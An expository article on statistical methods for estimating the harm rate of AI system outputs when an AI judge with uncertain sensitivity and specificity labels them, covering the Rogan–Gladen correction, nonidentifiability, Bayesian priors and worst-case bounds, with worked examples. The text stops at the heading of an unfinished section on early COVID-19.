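# Estimating harm rates with an AI judge of uncertain accuracy: Bayesian models and worst-case bounds

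## The harm rate, the judge and its two error rates

The harm rate of an AI system is the share of its outputs that are harmful under a stated definition. Epidemiologists call the corresponding quantity for a disease its prevalence, and most of the statistical methods for estimating harm rates come from their work on screening tests. A deployed system produces far more outputs than people can read, so its developer usually has a second AI system, the judge, label each output harmful or harmless. The share that the judge labels harmful is the flag rate. It would equal the harm rate if the judge made no mistakes, but real judges miss some harmful outputs and flag some harmless ones. An analyst who knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake can correct for both with a one-line formula, but if the analyst knows these two error rates only roughly, many harm rates are compatible with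 the same flag rate.

The harm rate also depends on what one counts. At Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) measure the fraction of user views on a given day that went to content violating a given policy, so a violating post with a million views counts a million times as much as one with a single view. They note that companies turn to automatic labels because violations are often rare and human labelling is costly. If one output in a thousand is harmful, a person has to read about a thousand outputs to find each harmful one.

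AI developers want harm rates mainly to decide whether to release a model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Carroll (2026) argues that most ordinary safety tests give little evidence of how often a model will misbehave in use, because they cover too few situations, use unrepresentative prompts and are recognisable as tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes an alternative in which the company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply, has the candidate model write a new one, and counts the failures. OpenAI registered predictions in advance for 20 types of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 Thinking, analysed about 1.3 million conversations across several models, and says the results have already informed decisions about deployment.

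In a companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models each write new replies to about 100,000 public conversations. A judge built on GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies in 19 categories. They used the share the judge flagged as the rate, down to 0.001%, or one conversation in 100,000. At that level, one false alarm changes the estimate as much as one real failure.

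### The flag-rate equation and its inverse

Two numbers describe the judge's mistakes. Sensitivity (Se) is the probability that the judge flags a harmful output. Specificity (Sp) is the probability that it passes a harmless output, so 1 − Sp is the false-positive rate. θ denotes the harm rate and p denotes the flag rate.

An output can pick up a flag in two ways. It may be harmful, which happens with probability θ, and the judge may catch it, with probability Se; together these contribute θ·Se. Or it may be harmless, with probability 1 − θ, and the judge may flag it by mistake, with probability 1 − Sp. No output is both harmful and harmless, so the two contributions add up:

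p = θ·Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms in θ turns this into a straight line:

p = (1 − Sp) + θ·(Se + Sp − 1)

Subtract 1 − Sp from both sides, divide by the bracket, and the harm rate comes out:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence and gave the adjustment. They may not have been the first, since *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) credits them with popularising the method and also cites a 1970 paper by Levy and Kass.

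The bracket in the denominator is called Youden's J. *Index for rating diagnostic tests* (Youden, 1950) proposed it as an objective way to rate imperfect tests and to decide whether two of them differ. Here, J is the judge's flag rate on harmful outputs minus its flag rate on harmless ones. A perfect judge has J = 1. If J = 0, the judge flags both groups equally often, so its flags carry no information about θ. J is the slope in the straight-line form, so when the harm rate rises by one percentage point, the flag rate rises by J percentage points. Estimating the harm rate from the flag rate therefore multiplies any error in the flag rate by 1/J.

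That multiplier can be large with real judges. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J for two language models that graded other models' exam answers as right or wrong. J ranged from 0.67 on mathematics to 0.09 on biology, where the confidence interval extended below zero. At J = 0.09, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate becomes an error of about eleven points in the corrected rate.

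However, two judges with the same J can have different error rates. The textbook chapter *Binary diagnostic tests* points out that a sensitivity of 0.9 with a specificity of 0.7 gives the same J, 0.6, as a sensitivity of 0.7 with a specificity of 0.9. With a harm rate of 2.5%, the first judge would flag about 32% of outputs and the second about 12%. When harm is rare, the share flagged depends mostly on the false-positive rate, because nearly every output is harmless.

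### From screening tests to language-model judges

Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied the correction to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026; first posted November 2025). They criticized the common practice of reporting the raw share of answers that a judge marks correct, often with no error bars. In their simulations, with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels per run, the usual 95% interval around the raw share almost never contained the true value, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of error canceled out. The interval around the corrected estimate contained the true value about 95% of the time.

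In their notation, "positive" means a correct answer, so their sensitivity is the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer. This is specificity when "positive" means harmful. Exchanging Se with Sp and replacing θ by 1 − θ and p by 1 − p gives the same formula.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) credits Lee and colleagues with the recipe and compares it with prediction-powered inference, which subtracts the judge's average error on a human-labelled sample from the flag rate, without estimating Se or Sp. The paper proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise in large samples if the labelled outputs are a random draw from the same traffic. Lee and colleagues reply, in effect, that they often are not, and that the older correction remains valid when the harm rate differs between the two data sets, as long as the judge's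 verdict depends only on the true label. The example below shows how much this can matter.

### A running example

A developer has a judge read 10,000 conversations, counting each as one output. The judge flags 300, so p = 3%. The developer wants to know whether the true harm rate is below 4%.

To measure the judge, the developer also has a validation set: 1,200 outputs that people have labelled and the judge has graded.

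| | Harmful (human label) | Harmless (human label) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 160 | 10 |
| Judge passes | 40 | 990 |
| Total | 200 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 160/200 = 0.80, specificity is 990/1,000 = 0.99, and J is 0.79. The correction gives

θ = (0.03 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.79 = 0.02 / 0.79 ≈ 2.5%

About 250 of the 10,000 conversations are harmful. The judge flags roughly 200 of them and misses 50, and it also flags just under 100 harmless conversations. Because these false alarms outnumber the misses, the flag rate is higher than the true harm rate. The two kinds of error balance when θ equals (1 − Sp) / [(1 − Sp) + (1 − Se)], which is 0.01/0.21, or 4.8%. When the harm rate is above that point, the same judge's flag rate is too low.

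Prediction-powered inference gives an estimate that is far too high here. The judge flagged 170 validation outputs, while people found 200 harmful ones, so on average it undercounts by 2.5 points, and adding those back to 3% gives 5.5%. This correction is misleading because one validation output in six is harmful, compared with about one conversation in forty. Rogan–Gladen uses only the error rates within each column of the table, so the mix of columns does not matter.

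The estimated harm rate can also be negative. If the judge had flagged only 80 conversations, the numerator would be 0.008 − 0.010. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that this happens when no harm rate could produce the observed flag rate with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. The cause is either chance or a wrong assumption about the judge's accuracy.

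### Sampling error and ignorance of the judge

The estimate of 2.5% is uncertain for two reasons, and more conversations cure only one of them.

The 10,000 conversations are a sample, and another 10,000 would yield a slightly different number of flags. If the developer knew Se and Sp exactly, this sampling variation would be the only uncertainty, and the 95% interval for the harm rate would run from about 2.1% to 3.0%. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so with a million conversations the interval would run from 2.5% to 2.6%.

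But the developer has only estimates of Se and Sp. The usual approximate variance of the corrected rate, which Rogan and Gladen gave and Lee and colleagues also use, has a term for each of the three estimated quantities:

Var(θ) ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J²

Here n is the number of conversations, m₀ the number of harmless validation outputs and m₁ the number of harmful ones. In the example, the interval widens to 1.6%–3.4%. Nearly three quarters of the variance comes from the middle term, for specificity, even though the developer has 1,000 harmless outputs and only 200 harmful ones. A hundred times as many conversations would narrow the interval only to 1.7%–3.3%, because n appears only in the first term.

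If people had labelled 1,200 randomly chosen conversations without a judge, a harm rate of 2.5% would have had almost exactly the same standard error, 0.45 percentage points, so the judge saved no human labelling on this estimate. Lee and colleagues found something similar on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark in which people vote between two models' answers. Even with unlimited judged answers, none of the seven judges they tested would have beaten direct human labelling on the same budget. The benefit of using a judge is that the developer can reuse the same 1,200 labels to estimate the harm rate in next month's traffic, provided the judge's error rates don't change.

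Validation sets are often much weaker than this one. Edwards and colleagues give the example of a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) were positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from 32 uninfected people in a separate study, one of whom tested positive.

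AI judges are more often tested on too few harmful cases. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by the company that employs several of them. Their judge looked for signs of suicide risk or self-harm in the conversation rather than for harmful replies, but the same statistics apply. Clinicians who did not see the judge's verdicts reviewed 600 random conversations and found 6 true cases. The judge had flagged all 6, so its measured sensitivity was 100%, with a 95% interval from 54% to 100%. It had also wrongly flagged 5 of the other 594, so its specificity was 99.2%, but only 6 of its 11 flags were correct.

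At the same threshold, the judge flagged 482 of the full 20,000 conversations, or 2.4%. The corrected harm rate is about 1.6% using the judge's measured accuracy, but 2.9% if sensitivity is at the bottom of its interval. Running the judge on more conversations would not show which figure is right.

Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, make the same point with a far larger sample. They took a survey of 61,075 people in Spain and assumed that 5% had tested positive for past COVID-19 infection. The antibody test's sensitivity was 82.1%, with an interval from 69.6% to 91.1%, and its specificity was 100%, with an interval from 96.5% to 100%. Treating 82.1% and 100% as exact gives a short interval around 6.1%, which does not overlap the short interval around the raw 5%. But the corrected prevalence would be 1.9% if specificity were 96.5%, and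 7.2% if sensitivity were 69.6%. When they allowed for this uncertainty, their interval was wide enough to include very different stages of the epidemic. They add that the share of positive tests is not enough to determine the prevalence, however many people are tested.

The developer's interval of 1.6%–3.4% lies wholly below 4%, but it holds only if the judge errs at the same rates on live conversations as on the validation set. If the judge caught half the harmful live conversations instead of four fifths, with specificity unchanged, the same 300 flags would imply a harm rate of 0.02/0.49, or 4.1%. Running the judge on another million conversations would not show which sensitivity is correct. One response is to put a prior on the judge's accuracy, a probability distribution over the possible values of Se and Sp, and derive the distribution of harm rates from it and the data. The other is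 to state only limits on Se and Sp and report the whole range of harm rates they allow.

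## Why verdicts alone leave the harm rate undetermined

Without a validation set, the judge's verdicts on the 10,000 conversations would give the developer only the 3% flag rate. The flag-rate equation relates that number to three unknowns: the harm rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal (1995) describe the same problem in medical testing in *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests*. When the number of people tested is known, the count of positives determines the count of negatives, so a single test yields only one independent number for the three parameters.

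### The same 300 flags at four harm rates

Each row of this table gives a flag rate of 3%, up to rounding:

| Harm rate θ | Sensitivity | Specificity | Harmful conversations | Harmful and flagged | Harmless and flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | any value | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| 2.5% | 0.80 | 0.99 | 253 | 203 | 97 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 1 | 500 | 300 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.10 | 1 | 3,000 | 300 | 0 |

In the first row, the system does no harm and every flag is a false alarm. In the last row, the judge raises no false alarms but misses 2,700 harmful conversations. The harm rate is below the developer's 4% limit in the first two rows and above it in the others.

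A million more conversations would not help choose between the rows. The number of flags in a sample depends on the three unknowns only through p, so a given number of flags is equally probable under every combination with the same p. The extra conversations would cut the margin of error on the flag rate from about 0.33 percentage points to 0.03, but all four rows would still fit the data. Gustafson (2005), in *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information*, calls a model nonidentifiable when different parameter values give the same distribution of observable data.

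The identified set is the set of harm rates that remain possible with unlimited data. With verdicts alone, it is the whole interval from 0 to 1. For example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.03 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 3% of harmful outputs and 3% of harmless ones, so it flags 3% of all outputs whatever the harm rate θ is.

### More judges and repeated prompts

Without further assumptions, the identified set is still [0, 1] even if the developer collects more verdicts on each conversation, by asking several judges or by asking one judge several times. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove this for any number of judges and prompts in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*. The result holds even though the extra verdicts give the developer more data. With three judges, for example, the developer can see how common each of the eight possible patterns of verdicts is.

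Let r stand for one complete pattern of verdicts on a conversation, covering every judge and every prompt. Let π(r) be the share of all conversations with that pattern, f₁(r) its share among harmful conversations and f₀(r) its share among harmless ones. Then

π(r) = (1 − θ)·f₀(r) + θ·f₁(r)

The developer observes π but not f₀, f₁ or θ. Suppose the verdicts are unrelated to harm, so that f₀ and f₁ both equal π. The right-hand side becomes (1 − θ)·π(r) + θ·π(r), which equals π(r) for every θ. Every harm rate therefore fits the verdicts perfectly, which completes the proof. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer do not claim that this result is mathematically new, since it follows from known results about mixtures of two unknown distributions. They value it as a check on applied work.

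Suppose three judges read the 10,000 conversations. All three flag 200, exactly one judge flags each of another 300, and none flags the remaining 9,500. These verdicts are possible whether 9,000 conversations are harmful (180 in the first group, 270 in the second and 8,550 in the third) or only 100 are (2, 3 and 95). This could happen if the judges all react to violent vocabulary that is equally common in harmful and harmless conversations. They would then often agree, but their agreement would carry no information about harm.

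Agreement between judges is an especially poor guide to their accuracy when flags are rare. Two judges that each flagged 3% of conversations at random would agree on 94% of them, because both would pass nearly everything. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that real safety judges often gave the same dominant label, such as "safe", which produced high raw agreement but little agreement beyond chance. Correcting for chance would identify the two random judges but not judges that share an irrelevant cue, because those judges agree more often than chance predicts.

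Asking a single judge the same question repeatedly also adds less information than the number of verdicts suggests. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected ten verdicts per item from each of seven open-weight models, which judged whether answers matched a reference. On a set with about as many right answers as wrong ones, the ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent verdicts. If a judge always repeats its first verdict, the developer has no more information than in the table above.

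Zhang and Martinez prove that five or more repeats can identify the rate for almost all parameter values, assuming that J is positive and that a beta-binomial distribution describes the correlation between repeats. Their result is consistent with the impossibility proof, which makes neither assumption.

### Assuming that the judge is better than chance

Few developers would deploy a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to harm, which is the case the proof relies on. But the proof still holds if we assume that the judge flags harmful outputs at least as often as harmless ones, or Se ≥ 1 − Sp, because an uninformative judge flags both equally often and so satisfies this assumption.

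Chen, Rambachan and Tamer show that stronger-looking assumptions about panels also leave the identified set at [0, 1]. Under first-order stochastic dominance, harmful outputs receive k or more flags at least as often as harmless outputs do, for every number k. Under the monotone likelihood ratio assumption, each additional flag makes harm at least as probable as before. The set stays this wide because both assumptions allow harmful and harmless outputs to have identical distributions of flags.

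Insisting that the judge be strictly better than chance does not help either. Pick any harm rate θ and a small number ε, and set

Se = p + (1 − θ)·ε and 1 − Sp = p − θ·ε

Youden's J then equals ε, which is above zero, and the flag rate is still exactly p. For example, if θ = 50%, a judge that flags 3.1% of harmful outputs and 2.9% of harmless ones is better than chance and flags 3% of outputs overall.

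To learn anything about the harm rate θ, the developer must specify how much better than chance the judge is. Even a modest assumption narrows the range. If the judge flags at least 4% of harmful outputs and at most 2% of harmless ones, θ must lie between about 1% and 75%. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer would treat a calculation based on such a margin as a sensitivity analysis unless independent evidence supports the margin.

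The better-than-chance assumption removes one kind of ambiguity. Gustafson notes that every solution has a mirror image in which the labels "harmful" and "harmless" are swapped. The mirror image of the table's second row is a harm rate of 97.5%, with a sensitivity of 0.01 and a specificity of 0.20. Requiring J to be positive excludes it. That would be enough to identify the harm rate if those were the only two solutions, but a single flag rate has infinitely many others.

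The assumption also gives the developer some information about the judge. The flag rate is a weighted average of Se and 1 − Sp, with weights θ and 1 − θ, and an average lies between the two numbers that go into it. If Se is the larger, then

1 − Sp ≤ p ≤ Se

So the judge's false-positive rate on these conversations is at most 3%, and its sensitivity is at least 3%. The first bound means specificity is at least 97%, which excludes many bad judges, but the second excludes almost none because sensitivity could still be anywhere from 3% to 100%.

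The developer can use the first limit to check a claim about the judge. Suppose the judge's supplier measured a specificity of 95%. If that figure held for the developer's traffic, a better-than-chance judge would flag at least 5% of conversations, even if none were harmful. A flag rate of 3% in a large sample would therefore mean that the supplier's figure is wrong for this traffic, but the developer still would not know how much of the traffic is harmful.

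### No valid short interval without outside information

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that no confidence interval, however cautious, can solve this problem. Suppose a procedure computes an interval for θ from a sample of verdicts, and the interval contains the true harm rate with probability at least 1 − α under every possibility that the assumptions allow. If those possibilities include uninformative judges, the procedure must return the entire interval [0, 1] with probability at least 1 − 2α. For a 95% interval, where α is 0.05, the procedure must return [0, 1] at least 90% of the time.

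The argument compares two extreme cases, one where no output is harmful and one where every output is. The verdicts are unrelated to harm and have the same distribution in both cases, so the procedure behaves identically. To be valid in both, its interval can exclude 0 with probability at most α and can exclude 1 with probability at most α. The interval therefore contains both 0 and 1 with probability at least 1 − 2α, and any interval within [0, 1] that contains both is all of [0, 1].

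This argument holds for any sample size. Reporting a set with gaps instead of an interval helps little, because a valid 95% set must still have an average total length of at least 0.95. Even if a developer already knew that the harm rate was below 10%, a valid 95% set would have to cover, on average, at least 9.5 of those 10 percentage points.

The usual 95% interval around the flag rate, about 2.7% to 3.3% in the running example, is therefore not a valid interval for the harm rate. Studies still commonly publish only the uncorrected rate. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) cites a review of 69 prevalence studies that had no error-free reference test. None of the 69 reported a corrected prevalence or indicated how accurate its tests were.

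### What outside information can add

The most direct remedy is to use validation labels, as Lee and colleagues do. These add estimates of sensitivity and specificity to the flag rate, so there are three observed numbers for three unknowns. However, the judge's error rates must be the same on the live conversations as on the validation set, and Lewis and Torgerson stress that a test's accuracy depends on the population in which it is measured.

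Independence between judges is a second source of information. If their errors are unrelated within each true class, an analyst can work out their error rates from the pattern of agreement between them. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer do not assume independence, because language models share training data and methods and so may make the same mistakes.

A third option is to use a prior. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, conclude that an analyst who has only the number of positive tests needs an informative prior on sensitivity and specificity. More verdicts cannot correct a poor prior, because two combinations of harm rate, sensitivity and specificity with the same flag rate fit any sample of flags equally well. If the prior makes one combination twice as probable as the other, it is still twice as probable after a million conversations.

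Joseph and colleagues relied heavily on this outside knowledge when they analysed a survey of 162 Cambodian refugees in Montreal who had been tested for a parasitic worm. Stool examination was positive for 24.7% of the refugees and a blood test for 77.2%. The researchers asked a panel of experts for plausible ranges of each test's accuracy, combined these with the results of both tests, and estimated that 76% were infected, with a 95% interval from 52% to 91%.

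However, an infection rate of 30% fits the two positive rates about as well as the 76% estimate does, if the stool examination has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, and the blood test has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.30. The main reason to reject this explanation is that the experts put the sensitivity of stool examination between 5% and 45%. If they were wrong about that, the 76% estimate could be far too high.

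Gelman and Carpenter found a similar dependence in a survey of COVID-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, where 50 of 3,330 people tested positive. They used data on the test's accuracy from 13 studies of specificity and 3 of sensitivity, and allowed accuracy to vary between studies. The 95% interval for prevalence ran from 0% to 16% with a weak prior on how much accuracy varied, but from 0.1% to 2.1% with a stronger prior and the same data. Three studies were too few to show how much sensitivity varies, so the prior largely determined the interval's upper end.

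The last option is to place limits on the judge's error rates and accept a range for the harm rate. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) recommends this approach for data from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when little was known about the accuracy of the tests, because it needs only weak, believable assumptions. Even with unlimited conversations, a range for the judge's accuracy gives only a range for the harm rate, as *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) points out for medical tests. But the range can be much shorter than [0, 1]. If the developer is sure only that the judge catches at least half of all harmful conversations, then 300 flags mean that at most about 600 of the 10,000 conversations are harmful.

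## Bounds from limits on the judge's error rates

The ceiling of about 600 harmful conversations came from assuming that the judge catches at least half of the harmful ones. A similar assumption about specificity gives a lower limit on the harm rate. If both assumptions are true, they give a range that holds however many conversations the judge reads.

### From limits on accuracy to a range

Suppose the developer is confident that sensitivity is at least a and specificity is at least b. The flag rate p consists of correct flags, θ·Se, and false alarms. The false alarms cannot be negative, so p is at least θ·Se and therefore at least θ·a. Dividing by a gives the upper limit, θ ≤ p/a. For the lower limit, take the judge that raises the most flags the assumptions allow. It catches every harmful output and wrongly flags a share 1 − b of the harmless ones, so p is at most θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b). Solving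 for θ and adding the fact that a rate lies between 0 and 1 gives

max(0, (p + b − 1)/b) ≤ θ ≤ min(1, p/a)

With p = 3%, a = 0.60 and b = 0.98, the harm rate lies between 1.0% and 5.0%. The upper limit depends only on the sensitivity assumption and the lower limit only on the specificity assumption, so a developer who can justify just one of them still gets the corresponding limit.

Developers can often cap the judge's accuracy as well. The validation set gave 0.80 and 0.99, but the judge may do worse or better on live traffic. Suppose the developer allows sensitivity anywhere from 0.60 to 0.95 and specificity anywhere from 0.98 to 1. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives a harm rate for each pair of values, and its derivatives show which pairs are extreme:

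∂θ/∂Se = −θ/J and ∂θ/∂Sp = (1 − θ)/J

With J positive and θ between 0 and 1, the first derivative is never positive and the second is never negative. If the judge catches more of the harm, the same 300 flags correspond to fewer harmful conversations. If it raises fewer false alarms, more of the 300 flags are real. The lowest harm rate therefore combines the highest sensitivity with the lowest specificity, and the highest combines the lowest sensitivity with the highest specificity:

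lowest θ = (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01/0.93 ≈ 1.1%

highest θ = (0.03 + 1 − 1) / (0.60 + 1 − 1) = 0.03/0.60 = 5.0%

These two corners are the combinations of sensitivity and specificity that a shift in the judge's threshold would produce. A stricter threshold for flagging lowers sensitivity and raises specificity, and a looser one does the reverse.

Uncertainty about specificity adds more to the width of the bounds than uncertainty about sensitivity, even though sensitivity has a much wider range. The derivatives near the central estimate show that a one-point change in specificity changes the harm rate by about 1.2 percentage points, while a one-point change in sensitivity changes it by about 0.03 points. If specificity were exactly 0.99, the 35-point uncertainty about sensitivity would give harm rates from 2.1% to 3.4%. If sensitivity were exactly 0.80, the two-point uncertainty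 about specificity would give a range about twice as wide, from 1.3% to 3.8%.

When harm is rare, allowing for a small false-alarm rate can also reduce the lower limit to zero. Ziegler (2020), in *How many people are infected?*, applied the two-sided bounds to voluntary mass testing for COVID-19 in Austria, with sensitivity between 53.58% and 87.65% and specificity between 99.53% and 100%. In Graz, 0.90% of tests were positive. If the people who came forward were representative, between 0.49% and 1.68% of the city was infected. In most other counties, fewer than 0.47% of tests were positive, so false alarms alone could account for every positive result and the lower limit was zero.

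### Limits on overall accuracy

*Skip sequencing* (Manski and Molinari, 2008), a paper on survey questions that people answer wrongly, gives the version of these bounds in which sensitivity and specificity are both at least 1 − λ. Manski and Molinari credit this version to Horowitz and Manski, who derived it in 1995 from a model of contaminated data, and to later work by Molinari on misclassification.

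They also treat a weaker assumption, similar to what suppliers of judges often advertise, that the judge is right on at least a share 1 − λ of all outputs. The harm rate then lies within λ of the flag rate. In their example, 7.3% of elderly respondents reported needing help with bathing. If the error rate was at most λ = 0.25 within each class, the true share was at most 9.7%. If that limit applied only to answers overall, the true share could be as high as 32.3%, because errors can concentrate in the smaller group. In the running example, if the judge is guaranteed to be 95% accurate overall, the harm rate could be anywhere between 0% and 8%. A judge that flagged nothing would meet that guarantee if harm were below 5%.

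All these formulas require a value for λ or for the separate floors. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a paper on diagnosing rare diseases, does not use the 1995 bounds because its data gave no limit on the error rate, and without one the bounds run from 0 to 1.

### Sharpness

Bounds are sharp if every value between them is compatible with the data and the assumptions, so that narrowing the range requires more information or stronger assumptions. The bounds of 1.1% and 5.0% are sharp. As sensitivity falls steadily from 0.95 to 0.60 and specificity rises from 0.98 to 1, the implied harm rate rises continuously from 1.1% to 5.0%. Each pair of values along the way is within the assumed limits and, at the implied harm rate, would result in the judge flagging exactly 3% of conversations. For example, a harm rate of 3% fits a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.991.

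Molinari's survey *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) warns that finding the sharp set can take great care even in simple problems. Looser bounds are less useful for prediction. They are also less likely to reveal a false assumption, because we detect one when no value satisfies the bounds, and looser bounds rule out fewer values.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that the one-sided bounds are sharp for any yes-or-no verdict. With such a verdict, only the flag rate is observed, but a graded score provides more information. Suppose the developer asks the judge about each conversation five times and records the share of answers that are flags. The same formulas apply to the average score if a is now a lower bound on the average score of harmful conversations and 1 − b is an upper bound on the average score of harmless ones. But the average omits the shape of the score distribution,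 which can rule out further values of the harm rate.

In another example, 150 of the 10,000 conversations receive five flags out of five, 750 receive one out of five, and the rest receive none. The average score is again 3%, and with a = 0.60 the simple formula again allows up to 500 harmful conversations. But the average score of the harmful conversations is highest when they are the ones with the highest scores. The first 150 then score 1 and the next 150 score 0.2, which gives an average of exactly 0.60. With more than 300 harmful conversations, the average would fall below the assumed minimum of 0.60, so the upper limit is 3%, not 5%. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer generalise this greedy assignment. A harm rate is possible only if, when the harmful outputs are assigned the highest scores, their average is at least a and the average of the remaining scores is at most 1 − b.

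Their simulation uses five repeated prompts, a true rate of 0.65 and an average score of 0.568. With both floors at 0.70, the simple bounds are 0.383 and 0.812, a width of 0.429. The rule narrows them to 0.479 and 0.784, a width of 0.305. It excludes a rate of 0.80, for example, because even the top-scoring 80% of items average 0.69, below the 0.70 floor. With both floors at 0.60, the rule helps much less, raising the lower limit from 0.280 to 0.317 and leaving the upper limit at 0.947.

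The size of the gain depends on how the judge's scores are distributed, and there is no gain if the judge always repeats its first answer. To set the floor, the developer needs validation data on the average score under repeated prompting, because the sensitivity of a single verdict under one prompt may be different.

### Several named judges

If several judges read the same conversations, each judge's flag rate and error-rate limits give a range for the harm rate. The true harm rate must lie in the intersection of these ranges, whether or not the judges' errors are independent. If the ranges do not overlap and sampling error cannot explain the gap, at least one of the assumed limits is wrong.

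Chen, Rambachan and Tamer tried this on 1,000 responses that experts had classified as toxic or not. The true rate was 0.650. Three models, all released in 2023, acted as judges:

| Judge | Flag rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Range from measured accuracy | Range from lower confidence limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.562 | 0.795 | 0.871 | 0.497–0.707 | 0.468–0.744 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.483 | 0.662 | 0.849 | 0.391–0.730 | 0.351–0.785 |
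| Claude-2 | 0.272 | 0.345 | 0.863 | 0.156–0.789 | 0.105–0.906 |

The ranges for the harm rate based on each judge's measured accuracy intersect at [0.497, 0.707]. If we knew only how many judges flagged each response, and not which ones, we could use only their average flag rate, 0.439, and their average accuracies. The range would then be [0.348, 0.731], nearly twice as wide. A vote count records two votes both when only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo flagged a response (25.0% of cases) and when only GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 did (1.0%).

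The loss can be large enough to leave no useful upper limit. For a further 28,194 responses, the data contained only vote counts, and the range was [0.554, 1].

However, the intersection is exactly GPT-4's own range, so the two weaker judges did not narrow it. A calculation with the full pattern of votes did not narrow it either. Naming the judges here only stopped the worse ones from diluting the best. A developer with one clearly superior judge could have got the same result from that judge alone.

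The measured accuracies are estimates from 650 toxic and 350 non-toxic responses, so Chen, Rambachan and Tamer replaced all six with lower confidence limits, chosen so that all six hold together with at least 95% probability. The range became [0.468, 0.744]. They call this calibration "honest", but acknowledge that it takes both the accuracies and the flag rates from the same 1,000 responses, where a fully valid method would use separate samples, and that it treats the flag rates as exact. A margin of three percentage points on GPT-4's flag rate, about right for 1,000 items, would move the upper limit by about four points. The judges were not run on new traffic, so the study also could not test whether their accuracy carries over to it.

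Both ranges are wider than the data require because they use only lower limits on accuracy. The first range allows for GPT-4 being more accurate than measured, although the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an estimate of 0.650 with the measured values. With upper confidence limits as well, the two-sided formula for GPT-4 alone gives a range of roughly 0.59 to 0.71.

The toxic responses were also common. If the harm rate were 2.5%, a judge with GPT-4's measured accuracy would flag about 14.6% of outputs, and the same lower confidence limits would put the harm rate between 0% and 19%. For rare harms, the judge's specificity matters far more than the number of judges.

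### Adding sampling error

The range of 1.1% to 5.0% is calculated as if the 3% flag rate were exact. With 10,000 conversations, the flag rate has a standard error of 0.17 percentage points, which gives a standard error of 0.18 points at the lower end of the range and 0.28 points at the upper end.

In 2004 Guido Imbens and Charles Manski showed how to build a confidence interval for a quantity when the data only narrow it to a range. An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, because the estimate can err in both directions. When the range is long compared with its standard errors, the true harm rate can be near only one end, so only an error at that end can make the interval miss. Extending each end by 1.645 standard errors is then enough. As the range shrinks towards a point, the multiplier must rise towards 1.96, and Imbens and Manski gave a formula for the values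 in between. Stoye's *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* notes that, for bounds of this kind, the method in practice amounts to taking the overlap of two one-sided confidence intervals. The result for the running example is 0.8% to 5.5%, and with a million conversations it would be 1.0% to 5.0%.

Cruder methods can make the range much wider when flags are rare. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer give a simple margin, which they describe as conservative, that is valid at any sample size. With 10,000 conversations, this margin is 1.5 percentage points, or half the flag rate, and the range would run from 0% to 7.5%.

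The limits on the judge's error rates may have sampling error too. If the developer trusted the validation set completely and took a 97.5% confidence interval for each error rate, sensitivity would lie between 0.73 and 0.86 and specificity between 0.980 and 0.996. The harm rate would then be between about 1.2% and 3.6%, before adding any error in the flag rate. The usual standard-error calculation gave 1.6% to 3.4%, even with the flag-rate error included. The bounds are wider because they assume that both error rates are off in the unfavourable direction at once, which is unlikely under the assumptions of the standard-error calculation. The remaining gap between 3.6% and 5.0% is the developer's allowance for live traffic that differs from the validation set, and no formula gives the size of that allowance.

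For the same reason, a range based on judgement should not carry a confidence level. *One Score, Two Decisions* explicitly reports its result, 5.2% to 24.4%, as a sensitivity range, not a confidence interval.

### The example of early COVID-19

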